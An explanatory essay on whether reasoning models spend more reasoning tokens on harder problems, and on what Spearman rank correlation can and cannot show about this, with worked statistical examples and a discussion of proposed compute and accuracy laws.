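# Does a reasoning model's test-time compute rise with problem difficulty, and can rank correlation show it?

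## What does it mean for compute to rise with difficulty?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o1 (2024) made the approach well known, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) brought it to models that anyone can download. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, gives an example in which the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model writes out three divisions with their remainders, then gives the answer, 21.

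Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer one question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Many people assume that harder questions take more test-time compute, and the companies that sell reasoning models encourage this assumption. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes the company's models as "using fewer tokens for simpler tasks and thinking harder for complex tasks". Anthropic tells its customers that how deeply Claude thinks depends partly on the complexity of the request.

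Standard training does not guarantee any of this. Developers typically reward a model for a correct final answer, and that reward does not tie the length of the reasoning to the difficulty of the question, as Palod, Stechly and colleagues point out in *Performative Thinking?* (2025). They warn against interpreting length as "thinking effort". They trained a small model to find paths through mazes, and it sometimes wrote until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens, even on grids with no walls.

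The most obvious reason to care whether compute rises with difficulty is that customers pay for every token, so long reasoning on easy questions wastes money. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) compared models on CogniLoad, a test of keeping track of several people through a list of changes. OpenAI's o4-mini got 76% of the questions right with an average of 6,232 tokens a question, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 75% with an average of 14,416. A benchmark that reports only accuracy doesn't show that difference, or whether a model failed the hard questions because they were beyond its ability or because it stopped working on them too soon.

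### Counting reasoning tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. A language model generates one token at a time, and each requires a pass through the whole network. Reasoning tokens are the ones it generates before its answer. In a sample response from OpenAI, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, and the other 162 are what the user sees. OpenAI says a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

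Test-time compute is usually measured by the number of reasoning tokens, since the two are close to proportional for a fixed model. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Laws of Reasoning benchmark, uses the common approximation that each token takes about 2*N* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). A model with 7 billion parameters then needs about 14 trillion operations for 1,000 reasoning tokens and 42 trillion for 3,000. Converting tokens to operations multiplies every count for a given model by the same constant, so it cannot change which question got more compute. The constant differs between models. A model ten times as large needs about ten times as many operations for the same number of tokens, so it's safest to compare token counts across questions within one model.

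Some of those tokens are padding, such as repeated sentences or "Wait, hold on". Zhang and colleagues removed this padding from the reasoning of two small DeepSeek models and found that roughly 86% to 93% of the tokens remained. Token counts before and after the removal correlated at 0.87 or higher. The filter matched set phrases and duplicates, so it would miss a long digression in new wording, but padding does not seem to ruin the measure.

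A more serious problem is that many companies don't release the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues regard their own results for a commercial Google model as less reliable for this reason. Anthropic returns either nothing or a summary written by a different model, so counting the words measures the summarizer's output, not the original reasoning. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning, so the billed count doesn't match the visible text either. OpenAI also hides the text but reports the exact number of reasoning tokens, which is enough to study how much a model reasons.

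Measured compute also depends on whether the final answer is counted. Kaiser and colleagues count all generated tokens, including the answer, because that number is available for both open and closed models. This does little harm when the answer is a single number, but when it is a list of a thousand moves, the count will rise with the length of the list even if the reasoning doesn't grow. Leaving the answer out can undercount the work. On some coding questions, the weakest model that Zhang and colleagues tested ended its reasoning immediately and worked through the problem in its answer, so its reasoning count was zero.

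Models also do some computation without writing it down. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, cites earlier findings that meaningless filler tokens help about as much as written reasoning on some tasks, and that researchers have built models that reason in internal numerical states and emit no words. A question that a model can settle in a few forward passes will therefore seem to take no compute if only written reasoning is counted. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also offer an "effort" control that raises or lowers token use for every question, so a comparison across questions only makes sense with the control fixed. Kaiser and colleagues note that token counts also leave out delay and energy, among other things.

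### Why one run is not enough

A language model normally picks each token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, so two runs on the same question may differ in their reasoning, its length, and the final answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough? (2026)* reports that DeepSeek-R1 may solve a problem quickly in one sample and struggle at length in another, whereas the length of reasoning in Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 varies less between samples.

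For this reason, Zhang and colleagues define compute as an expected value, the average number of reasoning tokens over all the chains a model might write for a question. They likewise define accuracy as the probability of a correct answer. Neither can be observed directly, so researchers estimate both from repeated samples. Zhang and colleagues used eight samples per question.

Suppose a model averages 1,000 tokens on an easy question and 1,200 on a harder one, and that single runs vary around each average with a standard deviation of 400. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped and each question is run once, the harder question will use fewer tokens about 36% of the time. With eight runs of each, the harder question will have the lower average about 16% of the time, and with 25 runs, about 4%. Accuracy is even noisier. For a question that the model solves half the time, one run gives 0 or 1,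 and the average of eight runs has a standard error of about 0.18.

Real data show the same effect. Arthur compared token counts with how long people took to answer the same 160 questions. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation, adjusted for question length, was 0.41 with a single run per question and 0.55 with the average of 25 runs. The two figures also come from different temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens), so averaging may not explain the whole increase, though Arthur attributes it mainly to reduced noise. The estimate for GPT-OSS-20B took 19 runs to settle, compared with 18 for Qwen3-32B and 8 for DeepSeek-R1.

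Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the variation between runs. A model at temperature 0 always picks the most likely token, so in principle every run should be identical. But *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) reports about as much spread in the results at temperature 0 as at 0.7, based on 30 runs of each set-up.

### What makes a question hard

Unlike token count, difficulty has no natural unit, so each study picks a difficulty measure, a way of ordering questions from easy to hard. Four kinds are common.

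The tidiest approach is to build the difficulty into the problem. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this puzzle and three others because they could raise the difficulty by adding pieces. Zhang and colleagues do something similar with questions that repeat one operation between 1 and 30 times. They define complexity as the number of elementary steps in the shortest correct solution.

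A researcher can also measure a problem's difficulty by how much computation a search algorithm needs to solve it. Palod and colleagues counted the operations that A\*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, needed to solve each maze.

Human solving time is a third way to measure difficulty, and it applies to questions with no obvious steps. Arthur gave 120 people the beginning and end of short stories and timed them as they chose the likelier explanation of what happened in between. But part of that time was spent reading. Item length and response time correlated at 0.67, so raw times would have ranked wordy questions as hard.

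The last kind is the failure rate, of people or of models. Test designers have long tried out new questions on large groups of people and inferred each question's difficulty from who gets it right, often with a family of statistical models called item response theory. As *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles? (2025)* explains, this is slow and expensive, and a new question has no score until enough people have answered it. Failure rates of models cost far less to collect. But if "hard" means that a model often gets the question wrong, then its accuracy falls with difficulty by definition, though we can still test whether it writes more on those questions.

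These measures can disagree, as two invented mazes show. Maze A is a row of 40 rooms, each with a single door onward, and the exit is in the last. In Maze B every room has two doors onward, and the exit is in one of the 64 rooms six doors from the start. Maze A is much harder by steps, because the route out takes 40 moves, compared with 6 in Maze B. But Maze B is harder by search effort. Finding the exit of Maze A means entering 40 rooms, while someone with no clue to the exit of Maze B will enter, on average, at least 66 of the 126 rooms beyond the start. If a model writes more on Maze B, a study that counts moves will record a failure to match compute to difficulty, and a study that counts rooms entered will record a success. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs (2025)* makes the general point that the length of a route can grow in line with the size of a problem while the search for it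 grows exponentially.

The same dispute arose over the Tower of Hanoi. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking (2025)* objects that the puzzle takes many moves but each is trivial to choose, so the number of moves measures how long a solution takes to carry out rather than how hard it is to find. In a preliminary test, several models were asked for a program to print the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, and they mostly got it right in under 5,000 tokens. The objection seems fair against calling the number of moves "difficulty", but it is weaker against using that number to measure work when the question requires every move to be written out.

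People and models can also disagree about which problems are hard. Shojaee and colleagues note that human contestants did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. They suspect that the 2024 questions were in the training data. If so, a model's failure rate partly measures how new a question is. On Arthur's story questions, however, people also did worse where most models failed. They scored 85% on questions that at least three quarters of the models got right and 49%, about the level of guessing, on questions that at least three quarters got wrong.

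### Three different claims

Compute rises monotonically with difficulty if a harder question never gets less compute than an easier one. People often confuse this with a weaker claim, that compute tends to rise with difficulty, and a stronger one, that it rises in proportion to difficulty. The invented averages below illustrate all three claims.

| Steps in the question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
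| Model A, reasoning tokens | 300 | 700 | 600 | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| Model B, reasoning tokens | 300 | 310 | 320 | 1,390 | 1,400 |
| Model C, reasoning tokens | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,500 |

Model A's compute tends to rise, but it falls between two and three steps. Model B's compute never falls, but it barely rises over the first three questions and then more than quadruples. Only Model C uses a constant 300 tokens per step.

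The companies' documentation says, in effect, that compute tends to rise with difficulty, which can be true despite many exceptions. A different claim is that compute never falls as difficulty rises. This applies to every pair of questions, so one genuine reversal refutes it. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with a possible reversal, in which DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,197 tokens on a question that asked it to square something and 817 on a longer question that asked for a sum and then the same kind of squaring. A model that spent exactly 500 tokens on every question would satisfy the claim, since its compute would never fall. However, as Zhang and colleagues write the condition, it also requires equal compute for any two questions of equal complexity.

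Claiming that compute grows in proportion to difficulty requires more of both the model and the difficulty measure than claiming only that compute rises. Doubling the number of steps or the solving time has a clear meaning. But a question that 40% of people fail is not clearly twice as hard as one that 20% fail, so a failure rate can rank questions but cannot by itself support a claim about proportion. Zhang and colleagues propose proportional growth as a law for an ideal model, with an allowance for introductory and linking text that becomes negligible on long problems.

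All three claims also depend on the range of difficulty tested. Shojaee and colleagues found that token use rose with puzzle size up to a point, then declined as the models stopped solving the puzzles. A study limited to puzzles below that point would have found only the rise.

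## What does a Spearman correlation measure, and what does it miss?

Zhang and colleagues judge whether compute rises with difficulty using only the Spearman correlation between the number of steps a question requires and the number of reasoning tokens a model writes. They write that a high value indicates that "compute grows monotonically with complexity", which is a stronger claim than the correlation can support.

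The Spearman correlation, usually written ρ (rho), runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two lists put the same items in nearly the same order. The English psychologist Charles Spearman set it out in a 1904 paper, while he was a graduate student. The paper also discussed how measurement error and a narrow range of cases distort correlations (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*). Both problems come up when researchers count reasoning tokens.

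### From ranks to a number

To get ρ, replace every value with its rank and then take the ordinary correlation of the two sets of ranks. The ordinary correlation is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line. If no two values are equal, there is a shortcut, which Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, give alongside the full definition:

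ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of items, *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. If the two orders match, every *d* is 0 and ρ is 1. If one order is the reverse of the other, Σd² reaches n(n² − 1)/3, its largest possible value, and ρ is −1.

Take Model A, the invented model whose compute dips between two and three steps.

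| Steps in the question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning tokens | 300 | 700 | 600 | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| Rank by steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank by tokens | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| d² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

Equal values share the average of the ranks they occupy. An example in the documentation for SciPy, a scientific software library, pairs the numbers 1 to 5 with 5, 6, 7, 8 and 7. The two sevens occupy the third and fourth places, so each gets rank 3.5. The shortcut is no longer exact when there are ties. Here it gives 0.825, while the full calculation on the ranks gives 0.821.

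When average token counts tie, ρ can be below 1 or undefined even if compute never falls as difficulty rises. A model that averages 300, 300, 600, 900 and 1,200 tokens on five questions of increasing difficulty has a ρ of 0.97 because of the tie. The model that spends exactly 500 tokens on every question has no ρ because all its ranks are equal, and SciPy returns "not a number" with a warning. Average token counts are rarely exactly equal, so this seldom matters for compute.

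### Only the order counts

Since ρ depends only on ranks, it stays the same under any change of scale that preserves the order. Taking logarithms of the token counts, for example, doesn't change ρ.

Spearman's ρ needs only the order of the questions, so it is convenient when difficulty has no natural unit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of most questions, but they can order questions by how many times each one repeats the same operation.

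However, ρ does not measure how much compute rises. Suppose a model averages 1,000 tokens at the easiest of 30 levels and about one more token at each level after that, reaching about 1,030 at the hardest. A second model's average rises steadily from 1,000 tokens to 30,000. Both models have a ρ of 1. If the hardest level takes 30 times as many steps as the easiest, the second model's compute has grown in proportion to the steps, while the first model's has grown by only 3%.

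The Pearson correlation uses the values themselves, so it responds to some differences that ρ does not. Here are both correlations for the three invented models with five questions each.

| | What compute does | Spearman | Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | Rises overall, with one dip | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Model B | Barely rises, then more than quadruples | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Model C | Rises by 300 tokens per step | 1.00 | 1.00 |

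Model A has a higher Pearson correlation than Model B, although Model A is the only model whose compute falls. ρ therefore orders the models better if the question is whether compute ever falls. Yu and Hutson note that ρ is also less sensitive to extreme values. If Model C averaged 15,000 tokens on the last question instead of 1,500, its Pearson correlation would drop to 0.74, but its ρ would still be 1. This is an advantage with reasoning models, which sometimes write until they hit their token limit.

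Pearson correlation also can't show whether compute is proportional to difficulty. It equals 1 for any rising straight line, whatever its starting point or slope, including the line from 1,000 to 1,030 tokens. Proportional growth requires a line that passes close to the origin, and checking that requires the token counts themselves.

Textbooks often recommend Pearson correlation for linear relationships and Spearman for other monotonic ones. Van den Heuvel and Zhan (2022), in *Myths About Linear and Monotonic Associations*, argue that this rule is too simple. They construct curved monotonic relationships where Pearson is better at detecting dependence, and linear ones where Spearman is better. Their argument is about detecting whether two quantities are related, which is much easier than determining whether one ever falls as the other rises.

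### How much of a fall a high score allows

A ρ of exactly 1 means every harder level in the sample got more tokens than every easier one. If there are no ties, any other value means at least one pair of levels is in the wrong order.

Spearman's ρ can be close to 1 even when the average token count falls over the hardest levels. In an example with 30 difficulty levels, the count rises up to level 25, then falls at every step to level 30 but stays above the count for level 24. Ranked by tokens, levels 25 to 30 are 30, 29, 28, 27, 26 and 25. The rank differences are 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5, so Σd² is 70 and ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 420/26,970 ≈ 0.984.

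In this example, compute falls over the whole top end of the scale, yet ρ is 0.984, which most readers would take as near-perfect evidence that compute keeps rising. The fall could also be large. If the model averages 10,000 tokens at level 24, it could average 20,000 at level 25 and then drop by almost half, to 10,100, by level 30, and ρ would still be 0.984.

Scattered small reversals lower ρ less than one sustained decline does. Suppose levels 1 and 2 swap places in the compute ranking, then levels 3 and 4, and so on up to 29 and 30. Compute falls at 15 of the 29 steps, but every rank is off by only one place, so Σd² is 30 and ρ is 0.993. A single swap of neighbours gives 0.9996, which rounds to 1.000 at three decimals, so a reported 1.000 over 30 levels doesn't rule out a single swap.

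Suppose there are 30 difficulty levels, and token use rises through the first 29 but is lowest at the hardest. Each of the first 29 levels then ranks one place higher in compute than in difficulty, and the hardest ranks 29 places lower, so Σd² = 29 + 841 = 870 and ρ is 0.81. Many researchers would call that a strong correlation, but it doesn't rule out that a model gives up on the hardest problems.

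Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, studies a similar gap in the validation of cheap tests that stand in for expensive ones. He calculates the largest possible loss from choosing with the cheap test, given only the published correlation between the two. Across 38 models, AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots, has a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes. Viola finds that this value alone guarantees nothing about the choice of the best model. This is a worst case, and a test with a correlation of 0.98 will usually do much better. The worst case matters here, though, because "compute never falls" is a claim about every pair of difficulty levels.

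Qoyyimi and Zitikis (2015) point out in *Measuring association via lack of co-monotonicity* that coefficients such as Spearman's add up agreement and disagreement over all the data and do not measure how far a relationship departs from being monotonic. In their study of school marks, they proposed an index that is zero only when the fitted curve never falls and that grows with the size of any fall.

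### The range of difficulty changes the score

A model's ρ also depends on which levels the researcher includes. For example, a model might use 100 tokens at level 1 and 100 more at each level after that, up to 2,000 at level 20. It then uses 1,950 tokens at level 21 and 100 fewer at each level after that, down to 1,050 at level 30. The first drop is only 50 tokens so that no two levels tie. This shape resembles the rise and decline that Shojaee and colleagues found on their puzzles.

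| Levels tested | Σd² | n(n² − 1) | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 20 | 0 | 7,980 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 30 | 1,430 | 26,970 | 0.68 |
| 11 to 30 | 1,430 | 7,980 | −0.08 |
| 21 to 30 | 330 | 990 | −1.00 |

All four rows describe the same model, with no noise. A researcher who stopped at level 20 would report a perfect correlation, and one who began at level 11 would report almost none.

The middle two rows have the same Σd². Levels 1 to 10 are the ten lowest in both difficulty and tokens, and their ranks match exactly, so they add nothing to the sum. They only increase *n*, which reduces the effect of the same disagreement on ρ. A benchmark designer can therefore raise ρ unintentionally by including more easy levels. With 70 even easier levels added below level 1, and compute rising steadily through them, ρ for the whole set of 100 would be 0.99, even though the decline over the ten hardest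 levels would be unchanged.

The −0.08 is misleading in a different way, because it suggests that level and token count are unrelated. In this example the level completely determines the token count, but compute rises and then falls, and the two halves nearly cancel in the correlation. A plot of the averages makes this obvious, which is a good reason to publish it with the correlation.

A narrow range of difficulty also lowers ρ when compute rises throughout, because the trend is then smaller relative to the noise. Suppose compute rises by exactly 100 tokens per level and the error in each measured average has a standard deviation of about 300 tokens. The Pearson correlation will be about 0.95 over levels 1 to 30, but about 0.7 over levels 1 to 10, and ρ behaves similarly. So two studies of the same model can get different values of ρ just because one used a wider range of difficulty.

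### Noise in the token counts

Measurement error weakens a correlation, an effect statisticians call *attenuation*. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives this effect for the Pearson correlation and notes that collecting more observations doesn't remove it. For reasoning models, this means that adding questions won't remove the attenuation if each question is still run only once, but running each question more times will reduce it.

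*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives the standard formulas. The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variance across questions that comes from real differences between them rather than noise. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. When difficulty is a known number of steps, its reliability is 1, so only the reliability of the token counts matters. If a single run has reliability *R*, the average of *K* runs has reliability *KR* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*R*).

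Suppose the true correlation is 1 and half of the variance in single-run token counts is noise, so the reliability *R* is 0.5. One run per question gives an observed correlation of about 0.71. Eight runs raise the reliability to 0.89 and the observed correlation to 0.94, and 25 runs raise the correlation to 0.98.

These numbers are fairly close to real ones. Arthur's correlation for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.41 with one run to 0.55 with 25. By the same formula, a single-run reliability of about 0.54 would account for the whole rise if the change in temperature had no effect.

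The formula is for Pearson correlations. Ranks complicate it because the same error in tokens can move a question several places where the counts are close together and none where they are far apart. Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement error and rank correlations*, derived sufficient conditions for measurement error to pull ρ toward zero. They also devised a correction that performed well in simulations and on Swedish data on parents' and children's incomes.

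Spearman suggested in 1904 that a correlation could be corrected for noise by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' estimated reliabilities, but the result can be badly wrong. Li and Ni took two scores of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn, each averaged over two training runs, and corrected the correlation between them within each of 100 classes of images. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 in size, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. This happened because some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by such a small number gives an enormous result. Li and Ni recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by cautious upper estimates of them. Running the model more times on each question seems a better remedy than a correction,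 when the researcher can do so.

Noise makes an intermediate ρ ambiguous. With eight runs per question, the model with *R* = 0.5 has an observed ρ of about 0.94, even though its true compute never falls. A model measured without noise has nearly the same ρ, 0.95, if its compute rises until level 22 of 30 and then declines through level 30 but stays above its value at level 21.

However, noise makes a high ρ less likely when the rise is trivially small. In the model that goes from 1,000 tokens to 1,030 over 30 levels, single runs might vary with a standard deviation of 400 tokens. Even with 100 runs at every level, each average would then be uncertain by about 40 tokens, which is more than the entire rise, and the observed ρ would typically be around 0.2. So a ρ close to 1 in real data suggests that the rise is large compared with the noise, but not that it is large compared with the total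 number of tokens.

### What a small p-value means

Papers and software usually report a p-value with ρ. This is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a starting assumption, the null hypothesis, were true. In SciPy's function for ρ, the null hypothesis is that the two samples have "no ordinal correlation". SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient*, a worked example, describes it as independence of the two measurements. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but not evidence that compute never falls as difficulty rises or, according to SciPy, that the effect is large.

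For the rise-and-fall curve, ρ over levels 1 to 30 is 0.68, and the standard calculation gives a p-value below 0.0001. That is very strong evidence of an association, but compute still falls at each of the last ten steps.

With only four difficulty levels, no Spearman correlation can be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Four levels have 24 possible orders, so even a perfectly rising sequence has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083.

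The standard p-value calculation is itself unreliable in small samples. It converts ρ to a *t* statistic, and according to SciPy's documentation, the resulting p-value is accurate only for very large samples, of more than about 500 observations. For Model A, with five questions and ρ = 0.90, it gives p = 0.037. A permutation test, which counts how many of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation at least that strong in either direction, gives 10/120, or 0.083, so the correlation is significant at the 0.05 level only under the standard calculation.

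Yu and Hutson found a further problem, which larger samples don't fix. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, much as compute and difficulty do over levels 11 to 30 of the rise-and-fall curve. In such cases, the common tests of whether ρ is 0 can have the wrong false-alarm rate. In one simulation with heavy-tailed data, the *t* test's false-alarm rate was 6.3% with 10 observations and 7.3% with 200, instead of the intended 5%. In other simulations, the error grew as the dependence became stronger. An ordinary permutation test has the same weakness, because shuffling one list simulates full independence, not just zero correlation. Yu and Hutson divide ρ by an estimate of its variability before shuffling, which kept the false-alarm rate near 5% in every case they tried.

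Even the repaired test checks only whether ρ differs from 0. A test that could reject monotonicity has to start from the assumption that compute never falls as difficulty rises, then check whether the observed falls are too large to be noise.

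## Why expect compute to grow in proportion and accuracy to fall exponentially?

The claim that compute never falls as difficulty rises is part of a larger theory by Zhang and colleagues. Under their compute law, an ideal model's compute grows in proportion to difficulty. Under their accuracy law, its accuracy falls exponentially because each additional step multiplies the chance of a correct answer by the same factor.

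### Complexity and the two laws

Zhang and colleagues count steps on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol per step according to fixed rules. A verifier accepts or rejects any proposed sequence of steps as a solution to a question *x*. The complexity of the question, κ(x) (kappa), is the length of the shortest sequence that the verifier accepts. If no sequence solves the question, κ(x) is infinite.

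Write C(x) for a model's average number of reasoning tokens on the question, and A(x) for its accuracy. The laws are then:

C(x) ≈ α κ(x)

A(x) = exp(−λ κ(x))

Here α is the number of tokens per step, and λ (lambda) sets how fast accuracy falls. Both are constant for a given model with fixed settings. The accuracy law applies only to questions the model has some chance of solving.

Accuracy falls exponentially if each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and one failed step makes the answer wrong. Then A = p^κ, which is the accuracy law with λ = −ln p. At 99% per step, λ is about 0.01, and accuracy at 30 steps is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that it drops below half at 69 steps.

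The table below assumes that each step has 99% accuracy and takes 50 tokens. The last two columns show the average compute needed to rerun the model from scratch until it gets the answer right.

| Steps | Tokens per run | Accuracy | Runs per correct answer | Tokens per correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 500 | 90% | 1.1 | 553 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 74% | 1.4 | 2,028 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 37% | 2.7 | 13,660 |
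| 300 | 15,000 | 5% | 20.4 | about 306,000 |

The compute for one run grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the compute needed to get a correct answer grows exponentially. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same result from the two laws in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, a study of when a model can keep its intermediate results instead of starting again.

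### Do errors behave this way?

Real errors are not independent. Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, a coding system, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap may arise because edits fail more often on harder tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term *self-conditioning* for errors that lead to more errors, and estimates that something similar occurs in 20% to 48% of failures on three tests of AI agents.

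This is less of a problem for the accuracy law than it seems. If one failed step ruins the answer, later errors don't matter, so the law only requires each step to have the same chance of success when every earlier step was right.

But a reasoning model can sometimes notice and fix a mistake, so one failed step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of making one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are free of errors if the model never repairs them, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step. Even with repair, accuracy in this example eventually falls exponentially, but by about 0.5% per step instead of 3%. So repair changes λ but not the long-run shape, as long as the chances of error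 and repair stay constant.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises a different objection, that errors concentrate in a small share of key tokens. It cites a measured share of 9% in ordinary text. If only 9 of every 100 steps carried a 1% risk, accuracy after 100 steps would be 91%, compared with 37% if every step did. Accuracy would still fall exponentially, with a smaller λ, unless the share of risky steps changed as problems got longer or long reasoning made each new step less reliable.

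### Why compute might be proportional

Proofs about transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, show that proportional compute is possible. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer can reproduce *t* steps of a Turing machine with *t* intermediate steps of its own. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs a transformer that writes one token per machine step, plus a number of tokens proportional to the input's length. Researchers design these networks on paper, so the proofs don't show that training produces anything similar.

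A transformer may also need far fewer tokens than a Turing machine needs steps, because it processes many symbols in parallel each time it generates a token. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model that limits how much information a network can combine per token. They proved that in this model, three tasks, including deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s, need a number of tokens at least proportional to the input size. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all three almost perfectly, and its token count rose roughly linearly as the input size grew from 5 to 101.

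On some other tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, models did not write more as the inputs grew, and they could reach near-perfect accuracy without any reasoning. A Turing machine has to read the whole list, so κ grows with the list's length. The compute law therefore fails on this task because the models are efficient. I think this is a serious problem for κ as a universal measure of how much a language model should write.

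### Two properties in place of complexity

Nobody can calculate κ for most questions. In principle, one could try every sequence of one step, then every sequence of two steps, and so on until the verifier accepts one. But with just two options at each step, there are about a billion sequences of 30 steps and about 10³⁰ of 100 steps. If the question has no solution, the search never ends, and there is no general way to tell in advance whether a search will end.

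Counting the steps in the obvious method gives only an upper limit on κ, because a shortcut may exist. One of Zhang and colleagues' example questions, which has a shortcut, describes a reactor that makes one unit of product per tick as long as it has raw material and a molecule called a cofactor. Each unit uses up one cofactor, and one cofactor returns at fixed intervals. Suppose there is plenty of raw material, the reactor starts with 3 cofactors, and one returns every 4 ticks. A model could find the total product after 30 ticks by working through every tick, or it could add the 3 starting cofactors to the 7 that return in time to be used, which gives 10 units. The same shortcut works for 300 ticks with hardly any extra effort. Zhang and colleagues checked their questions by hand for shortcuts such as repeating answers, but this example still has a simple formula.

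Since they can't measure κ, they test two properties that don't require its value:

- **Monotonicity.** If κ(x) ≤ κ(y), then C(x) ≤ C(y).
- **Compositionality.** If two questions are independent, asking them together takes about as many reasoning tokens as asking them separately.

The accuracy law has matching properties. A model is never more accurate on a more complex question, and its accuracy on independent questions together is the product of its accuracies on each. If it gets one question right 80% of the time and another 70% of the time, it should get both right 56% of the time.

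Zhang and colleagues define two questions as *independent* if the complexity of the pair is the sum of their complexities. Nobody can check this without knowing κ, so in practice they treat questions on different mathematical concepts as independent. They pair problems with different subject labels from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In one pair, both problems involve squares and square roots despite their different labels. The first asks how much shorter it is to cross a rectangular field diagonally than to walk along two sides, and the second asks for the solutions of x = √(11 − 2x) + 4.

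Liu and colleagues, who reuse these pairs, warn that questions from different subjects may not have independent chances of success, since shared formatting, for example, could affect both answers. The accuracies therefore need not multiply, even if the step counts add up exactly. Current models mostly fail the compositionality test, and some of that failure could come from the choice of pairs.

### From the two properties to proportionality

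Together, monotonicity and compositionality imply that compute is proportional to κ. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two questions of equal complexity. Monotonicity applies in both directions, so neither can get more compute than the other. Compute therefore depends only on κ, and we can write it as f(κ).
2. Ask *m* independent questions of complexity *u* together. Their complexities add up to *mu* and their compute adds up too, so f(mu) = m f(u).
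3. Compare any two complexities through a common multiple. Three independent 4-step questions make a 12-step question, and so do two independent 6-step questions, so 3f(4) = f(12) = 2f(6). If a 4-step question takes 200 tokens, a 12-step question takes 600 and a 6-step question takes 300. Each gets 50 tokens per step, and the same argument works for every other complexity.

The same proof with −ln A in place of C gives the accuracy law.

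Monotonicity alone is not enough, because it allows compute to grow out of proportion to complexity. Suppose a model uses κ² tokens on a question that takes κ steps. Its compute never falls as complexity rises, but it uses 100 tokens on a 10-step question and 400 on a 20-step question. It would therefore use 200 tokens to answer two independent 10-step questions separately and 400 to answer them together.

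Compositionality alone is not enough either. A model that uses 50 tokens per step on algebra and 200 on geometry could be perfectly additive, but it would use 500 tokens on a 10-step algebra question and 2,000 on a 10-step geometry question. The proof uses monotonicity only to rule this out, since monotonicity forces equal compute at equal complexity.

The proof also assumes an unlimited supply of independent questions. To compare complexities of 1,000 and 1,001, it combines 1,001 independent questions of complexity 1,000. MATH500 has only seven subjects, so a combination can include at most seven questions if independent questions must come from different subjects.

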